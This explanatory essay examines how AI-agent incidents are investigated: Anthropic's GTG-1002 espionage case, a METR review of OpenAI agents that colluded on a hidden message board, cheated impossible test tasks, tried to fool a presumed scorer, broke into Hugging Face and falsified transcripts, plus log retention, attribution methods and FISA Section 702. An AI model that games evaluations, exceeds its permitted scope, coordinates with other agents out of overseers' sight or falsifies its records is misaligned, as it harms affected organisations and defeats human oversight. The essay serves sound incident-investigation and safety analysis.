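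Investigators need to read the logs of the reruns as well as count their outcomes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read the logs from a standard test of airline customer service agents and found that the test had understated by nearly 50% how reliably the agents could succeed five times out of five. They also found failures that the scores had hidden. In a rerun set in a simulated hospital, an agent may leave the servers alone only because it never managed to log in.

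### What Anthropic could see of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected customers who were using Claude Code to break into other organisations. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

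Anthropic's own records were enough to show that Claude had acted and that people had directed it. The operators chose the targets and approved important steps. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

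That estimate leaves out a lot of human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude. If the operators also used other models, Anthropic's records would not have covered that use.

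The records partly explain why Claude cooperated. The framework split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators lied about the purpose. Anthropic improved its detection afterwards, so sending Claude the same prompts later would test a different system.

The transcripts were less reliable as evidence of what the attackers had achieved. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Anthropic does not explain how it validated the successful intrusions, although it did contact affected organisations.

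To establish state sponsorship, investigators would have to connect the accounts to people and those people to a government that ordered, paid for or knowingly used their work. Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for naming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

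The working hours came directly from Anthropic's logs, but they are the weakest of these reasons because several countries share China's time zone and an attacker can deliberately work Chinese office hours. The holiday narrows the possibilities a little. The overlap in infrastructure is probably better evidence, but it depends on earlier attributions being right. The choice of targets would suit a private contractor as well as a government unit. In August 2026, for example, the FBI blamed break-ins across the US government on a private Chinese company that it said sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). A model developer's logs would rarely show what a government knew about such a company or had asked it to do.

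Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models had little reason to use an American one whose developer was likely to notice. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. It may also just have wanted the best tool available. No public evidence supports either explanation.

### Could anyone check it?

Anthropic's public report describes the campaign phase by phase but contains no indicators of compromise (internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that other organisations can look for on their own systems). Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing they could act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures. The Stack's *Backlash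 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts the report with one that did include indicators, which the security company Volexity had published five weeks earlier on another suspected China-linked group that used language models.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had his own interest in the matter because Meta had released open models. His accusation is also hard to reconcile with the report's account of Claude inventing results, which a company trying to exaggerate the danger could have left out.

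Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to the copy of its story in the AI Incident Database. Sharing the indicators privately may have helped defenders without showing the attackers what Anthropic knew, but the public cannot tell whether any recipient tested the attribution or what they concluded. Publishing the indicators would have let victims look for intrusions and researchers test the claimed overlap with earlier groups, though the indicators could not have shown who employed the operators.

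No government appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution. Soon after the report was published, Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the claim "unfounded speculation". US politicians relied on Anthropic's own assessment, which the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) cites.

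Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath that December. In his prepared statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he expressed "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party was responsible. The oath made lying riskier, but the testimony still came from Anthropic, so it does not independently confirm the company's account.

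The most obvious occasion for official confirmation was in March 2026, when Gabbard (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate. Her example of AI in cyber operations was a data-extortion case from August 2025, and she did not mention GTG-1002. The omission is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding, because her statement was short and agencies often have reasons to keep quiet. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording and closer to what the public evidence supports.

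### Gaps in the records

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, according to Graham, so the relevant logs were still recent. Other incidents take longer to detect. In May 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI also limited how long it kept data. *Visibility into AI Agents* reports a 72-hour retention period for one Google option in 2024. Providers revise these terms, so investigators need to find out which terms applied to the account on the day of the incident.

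OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day retention rule, and nothing had flagged it at the time, the developer would have deleted the transcript more than three weeks before anyone looked for it.

The developer has even fewer records for customers with zero data retention, under which it does not store prompts and outputs after processing them unless the law requires it. In May 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered this to approved customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that it may make a full investigation impossible, but they suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could reduce misuse. Vetting would help less if an attacker stole an approved customer's access key, because the developer would still have no transcript of the attack.

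If a model is open-weight, even the developer's training records may not describe the version that acted, because a customer can train the model further after downloading it.

Large providers have far too many surviving records for people to read. OpenAI's search, for example, covered billions of runs. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002, although Claude had invented findings during the attack. Automated searches also tend to miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has told them to look for.

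Written reasoning can be incomplete because of how the developer trained the model. Ezell and colleagues cite research that found that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide the cheating instead of stopping. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence if the developer trained the model this way, and investigators can learn whether it did only from the training records.

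A developer searching its own files would generally rather blame a customer's misuse than a defect in its model. Anthropic's interests in the GTG-1002 case were mixed. The campaign embarrassed the company because its safeguards had failed to prevent it, but it also advertised Claude's abilities. In the same testimony, Graham used the campaign to support restrictions on adversaries' access to advanced chips. These interests are a reason to have someone else examine the original records, preferably in a form that would reveal later editing, though they don't make Anthropic's account false.

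### The case for keeping less

Longer retention would close some of these gaps, but it would mostly reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, because nearly all transcripts are unrelated to any incident. They contain users' medical worries, companies' unreleased code and lawyers' drafts. An agent's transcripts may also include passwords and the private emails of people who have never used the service. The longer a developer keeps this material, the longer a thief, a curious employee or a government with a court order can access it.

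After the attack, the hospital group would want the developer to have kept everything. But if its doctors used the same developer's model to summarise patients' notes, it would also have good reason to insist on immediate deletion. Ezell and colleagues point out that privacy law and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing some logs.

As a compromise, the developer could delete the text early and keep account details, timestamps and model versions for longer. These records reveal much less about people's lives and would often be enough to connect an account and a model to an attack. They would not show whether a person ordered the attack or why the model carried it out. Keeping full logs longer only for riskier uses, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, would preserve better evidence with less intrusion, if the developer can tell in advance which uses are risky.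 The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been researching medical spending, and a customer's agent with that task would probably not have been classed as risky.

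## What outside investigators could see at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, sixteen days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine its records of the attack. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Their work is a good test of how much outsiders can establish when a developer gives them access on its own conditions.

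### The terms

The original plan gave the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free to analyse the evidence, and estimate that this use was worth about $400,000. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it assesses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts access and model use from them.

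OpenAI set the period under investigation. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator control of the package service on 26 June, the start of the period, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, the end. Almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation covered the middle of a longer episode, since agents had been using forbidden message boards since May and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

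The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

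Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. They could establish which models acted and on what instructions, but examine only part of the cause.

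OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could describe the terms of the work, and it states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Those redactions include some context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, so readers cannot check the agents' exact words in those excerpts.

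### The records they had

The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the main message board, which OpenAI said it had made on 20 July. It contained about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

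Outside investigators could not run the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That ruled out reruns to test what had caused the model's behaviour.

The investigators could ask OpenAI staff for particular data, but they could not search the company's infrastructure themselves. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. This ended much of the attack the day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The investigators think that something outside the agents shut them down, but they do not know what, and OpenAI's system records might well have explained it.

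The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but some others may be off by hours. The estimates are good enough to put most events in order, but with hundreds of agents active at once, they are not enough on their own to match a command in Hugging Face's logs to a particular agent.

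The investigators relied almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the weeks before 7 July. The company told them that it had switched to a fresh copy of the package service on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board. They saw one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the investigators' first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. OpenAI had picked these transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That is a sensible way to find intruders quickly, but it is likely to miss both the agents that helped in less obvious ways and the earlier work that led to the attack.

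In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need, and offered to continue without it if their report could describe what data was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer because, it said, collecting everything would take substantially longer.

On the second visit, the investigators measured how much the selected transcripts left out. They took 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and the result suggested that the selected transcripts contained roughly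 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the investigators back to look at a fuller set.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched for transcripts of ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main message board, and supplied all 1,196 it found. Some of these were already in the earlier set. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the probable author of six more. Many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week.

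After the second visit, the investigators could sort the messages into broad types but did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. The fuller set let them identify nearly every author, so they could trace an assignment from the agent that gave it to the agent that carried it out, and work out how the joint projects had developed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of the names of two agents, not a stage of some project as they had thought. The first of these agents had started the board, and the second took over its research and directed many other agents.

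Investigators also needed the fuller set to count the attackers, since each transcript records one agent and 285 transcripts could not have shown 700 agents taking part. On the third visit, they learned that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, so investigators need to check a transcript against another source.

OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so comparing them could reveal gaps in the transcripts but not events missing from both. Hugging Face's reconstruction is a partial outside check, because it relied largely on logs that OpenAI did not control. Its count of recovered actions and the traffic on the message board both peaked on 11 July. Both sources also show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

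### What the agents were after

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

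The investigators found no sign that a person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents were instructed to break into a test program through one specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But they also received requests and assignments from each other on the board. The agent that took over from the board's founder sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received its orders often passed on parts of the work. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they complied. That training was outside the scope of the investigation.

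Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to its test, but the transcripts pointed to a different motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the test's programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks had begun looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the findings, writes that the agents developed a cheat that worked on any task within four hours.

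The agents had answers but held off submitting them because they had concluded, from reading the published paper about ExploitGym, that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent most of the next two days looking for ways to fool this scorer. That work led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

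Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own logs, because an intruder looking for answers and one looking for clues about the scoring would have opened the same files. The investigators' explanation depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. But it also fits what hundreds of agents did and wrote to each other over several days, which makes it much stronger than one based on a single transcript. Greenblatt mentions other motives as well, since some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

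The reasoning also suggests the agents had not simply misunderstood the limits of their task. One acknowledged that breaking into an outside company was beyond its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally stopped an agent. For example, the agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email the real owner of a dataset because it considered that social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none of them did so.

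METR's answer to OpenAI's added question was that the test had contributed. Its impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had launched so many agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, that they could organise large projects. That answer seems sound, but it explains only how the situation encouraged this behaviour. The investigators could not examine why these models responded to it that way, which probably depends on how OpenAI trained them.

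### Using one suspect to investigate the others

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The three investigators could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Safeguards initially blocked some of this work, as they had for Hugging Face, but OpenAI could switch them off for the investigators.

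The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the falsified records.

The investigators also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

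METR did not catch Sol lying, but says it cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators. Sol had, after all, just cooperated with other agents in work it knew was forbidden. Ordinary error seems a likelier explanation for the mistakes the investigators found. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

These problems could affect some findings more than others. The message totals come mainly from text-matching rules, which anyone with the data could rerun. The figure of about 700 attackers depends more on Sol, which classified which transcripts showed an agent taking part. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker still, since a model that favoured the agents could easily miss such attempts. A model from another developer could have provided a useful check, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant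 to show its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that difficulty.

### How independent was it?

Critics, some of whom praised the investigators, objected that three people and six days were far too little for an event of this size. They also objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and could remove text, and that METR's access to the next incident would depend on OpenAI's goodwill. They thought nobody should call the result independent. One argued that agents were already coordinating on an earlier message board by 26 June, so the behaviour began outside the period that METR could properly examine. He thought METR should have insisted on seeing that material and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

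The objection about the dates is strong, since the message boards went back to May. But withdrawing would have left the public with only the accounts of the two companies involved. The investigators also got much more data by staying. When they showed that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI checked the result, confirmed it and supplied the rest. A company trying to hide the attack's scale would have had little reason to do that.

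OpenAI's influence on the wording is harder to assess. It commented on drafts for more than three weeks, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it knew a report could discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

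This admission is unusually frank, and there is no sign that METR changed a finding to please OpenAI. The main numbers are unflattering to the company. But readers cannot tell which judgement calls the footnote refers to, and they would find it difficult to detect a milder tone or a less prominent criticism. An investigation board with a legal right of entry would not need the company to invite it back.

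METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary, although neither of the two projects investigated an incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but redacted nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, even though they cannot check the evidence.

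### What a full investigation would need

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such cases in a report that May, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

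Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that had rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove that cause.

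The table compares the access METR said this would take with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Access proposed in July | Access at OpenAI in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for use of the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
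| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, tests that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | None; also out of scope |

So the investigators had good access for working out what the agents did, but very little for working out why the models were disposed to do it. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts. The August report provided those facts about six weeks after the attack ended.

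The second stage would require OpenAI to decrypt the research model. OpenAI says the model is encrypted, not deleted, so the company presumably still has the weights. Keeping them locked away is a reasonable precaution given what the model did in July, but OpenAI could let investigators run it on an isolated system. The investigators could then give the model an impossible task without a message board, or a possible task with one, and see whether it still tried to break out.

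## What intelligence agencies can collect

METR's investigators could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited them in. A government that had used an AI agent to attack a foreign hospital would not give investigators such access, and the firm that rented out the server used in the attack might ignore a foreign court's order. Signals intelligence may then be the only way to find out who was behind the attack.

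### From a server to a government

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how an intruder got in. Operational analysts work out the wider campaign and the kind of group that could have run it. At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible and why. Conclusions become less certain at each level because files and connection records seldom reveal a motive. Agencies can compensate with other sources, and Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can draw on a wide enough range of sources, or "aperture", to attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty.

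In the hospital case, an agency would probably start with the rented server. Attackers often reuse servers and domain names because setting up new ones takes time and money. The agency might search its stored traffic and find that four months earlier the same server was sending commands to malware at a port authority. Both times, someone managed the server from the same office network abroad. That suggests a single operator, although the office network could itself be a relay the attacker had hijacked.

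The agency can then intercept the emails and calls of people in that office, which a private security company normally cannot do. Suppose the operator tells a colleague on Sunday that the agent was only meant to copy files, and that their manager is furious about the ambulances. That message would suggest that the operator worked within a chain of command and that nobody had ordered the agent to stop the laboratory servers.

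Identifying one person can be enough to identify an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, followed the nickname "cpyy" through registration records to a man named Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online albums showed military hats and a building that Hartley matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. An agency could have added intercepted messages to this kind of evidence.

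Analysts also compare the operation's tools, targets, servers and habits, including working hours, with those of groups they already know. When the US indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. Organisations also draw the boundaries between campaigns differently, so two agencies that blame "the same group" may not mean the same people.

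Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks that came to light in 1998, shows how drawing on many kinds of sources can help an investigation. The FBI was initially overwhelmed. A military task force combined the FBI's forensic data with signals intelligence, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which it used to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. This material let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

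AI agents make some of these comparisons less useful. An agent can work without breaks, and thousands of other customers may be using a model with the same coding habits. Researchers concluded that the same people had written Stuxnet and Duqu, two malicious programs, because the programs shared code that was not widely available. Commercial models are widely available, so shared coding habits are weaker evidence of a common author. Skill is also a weaker clue now. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, pointed to a state partly because almost nobody else could have tested it, but in 2026 an attacker with little skill used Claude and Codex to break into 14 companies. Interception probably loses less value than studying the code does, because people still rent the servers and talk to each other.

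### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that assigns a range of probabilities to each expression of likelihood.

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
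| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood, the chance that something is true, and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An analyst might write that the hospital's attacker was likely working for a foreign ministry, then add that confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a single intercepted message. The directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

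However, the directive does not define the confidence levels. Researchers at the National Intelligence University complained about this in a 2019 paper that the government released in 2024. Most agencies used the labels high, moderate and low, but they disagreed on the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also notes that unexplained confidence language appeared in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

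Companies use the same confidence terms but define them themselves. The security company Sophos, for example, reserves "high confidence" for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps, and warns that these judgements may still be wrong. When Anthropic expressed "high confidence" about who was behind GTG-1002, readers had no common standard to look up to see how much evidence that required.

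A conclusion that depends on several steps is less likely than any one of them. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a known group used the hospital attacker's server. If it did, they are 90% sure that the group works for a ministry, and if that is also true, 90% sure that the ministry ordered the attack. Each step is "very likely" on the official scale, but the chance that all three are true is about 73% (0.9³), which is only "likely". An announcement that blames the ministry should give the lower figure.

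### What interception could add about an AI system

Agencies would be most useful when the people or the developer behind a model are abroad. If Hugging Face's attacker had come from a foreign laboratory that denied involvement, intercepted messages might have shown its engineers discussing agents that had escaped from a test, or shown that the attack surprised them too. Either finding would bear on whether a person had ordered the attack, and could matter a great deal to governments deciding how to respond. The engineers could still be wrong about the cause. OpenAI, for example, had its own records but could offer only a hypothesis about what had made GPT-4o so flattering.

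Stolen weights are difficult to detect once they have left the country. The developer may notice the transfer, because the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, but a patient thief can encrypt the files and send them out in small pieces. An agency that already monitors the thief's servers might see the pieces arrive. It might also intercept a conversation about how to run the model, or recruit someone who has used it.

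If an agency obtains a copy of a suspected stolen model, it can ask the developer to compare it with the original. Any change to the file would alter its digital fingerprint, but limited further training usually leaves most of the weights close to their old values, so comparing them directly could still show where the model came from. Without a copy, the agency would have to rely on the model's behaviour, which is weak evidence because a rival can imitate a model by distillation without stealing its weights. A thief who keeps the weights on isolated machines and says little about them may leave almost nothing to intercept, so finding no sign of a theft would not show that the weights were secure.

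The three US agencies publicly accused six China-based firms of copying AI capabilities through distillation. The accusation does not show that the agencies can detect stolen weights, because a firm can distil a model by asking it questions through ordinary accounts. Part of the case could well have come from the developers, who hold the records of those accounts and have warned the authorities about distillation. The agencies may have added evidence about who controlled the accounts.

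Interception would usually reveal little about why an American laboratory's own agent had misbehaved. OpenAI's agents had no controller abroad whose orders an agency could intercept, and the best evidence of why they acted was in the company's transcripts. An agency might have traced the attack on Hugging Face back to OpenAI's network, or reported no sign of a foreign operator, but it would have been unlikely to discover that the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored.

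The Australian Signals Directorate learned of the Medicare intrusion only third-hand. Its foreign interception would have been little use against an agent that an American company was running for research, unless the directorate happened to be watching the portal's traffic at the time.

### When the agency's source is the developer

Some signals intelligence comes from companies that are legally compelled to provide it. In the US, the best-known power of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, limit what they keep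 about Americans and search what they collect. If the court approves it, agencies can direct communications providers to help them for up to a year, without a separate court order for each target.

Each target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the US, and the agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence. They usually specify a target by an email address or phone number. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. If the hospital's attacker worked abroad for a foreign state and used an American developer's model, an agency could try to collect his prompts and the model's answers. If he belonged to a purely criminal gang, the agency would find it harder to show a foreign intelligence purpose.

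This would work only if the developer counts as an "electronic communication service provider". FISA's definition includes companies that let users send or receive electronic communications, and companies that offer the public remote storage or processing. The Stored Communications Act uses the same two categories. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that AI companies belong to at least one of them under that law, and that prompts and responses are the contents of communications. A panel of lawyers convened by the law firm Perkins Coie thought many chatbots probably fell into both. FISA therefore probably covers hosted AI services, but neither discussion settles how the surveillance court would rule.

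In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, but exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change strengthens the case for including AI developers and the data centres they rent, but it might not cover everything a developer does. An earlier ruling that emptywheel (2023) analysed held that a company was not a covered provider for one of its services, because the test applied to the service and not to the whole company. Similarly, a developer could be covered for its public chatbot but have a stronger argument against being covered for agents it runs only for internal tests.

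The surveillance court's orders are classified, so outsiders may never learn whether an AI company has received a directive. If an agency says that secret intelligence confirms a developer's account of an attack, the intelligence may consist of prompts from the same developer's servers, in which case it would not independently confirm the account. The agency could still help by checking the developer's log against foreign servers or intercepted conversations.

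Section 702 might not fill the gaps in a developer's records. A directive that arrived after the attack could not restore transcripts that the developer had already deleted or had never stored under zero data retention. If an intelligence agency had been collecting from the account before the attack, it might have the only surviving copy.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026. The senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee told CNN that the two parties had been close to agreeing on an extension until President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reported that Pulte had no demonstrated national security experience and that Democrats would not support an extension after his appointment. Trump announced the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton as his nominee for the permanent post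 the day before the lapse (McDaniel, 2026), but Pulte was still due to serve in the meantime.

Collection under Section 702 has continued since the law expired. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and under the transition rules existing directives remain in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says that companies keep their protection from liability and that the court can still compel them to comply. Some carriers had warned that they could not be expected to bear the legal risk after the law expired. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants the law reformed, thinks the court would quickly order such a company to comply.

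The rules clearly preserve directives that providers already had. An AI developer that received its first directive after 12 June might have more room to challenge it. This could matter because many companies that now run large AI services were not major communications providers when Congress wrote the law.

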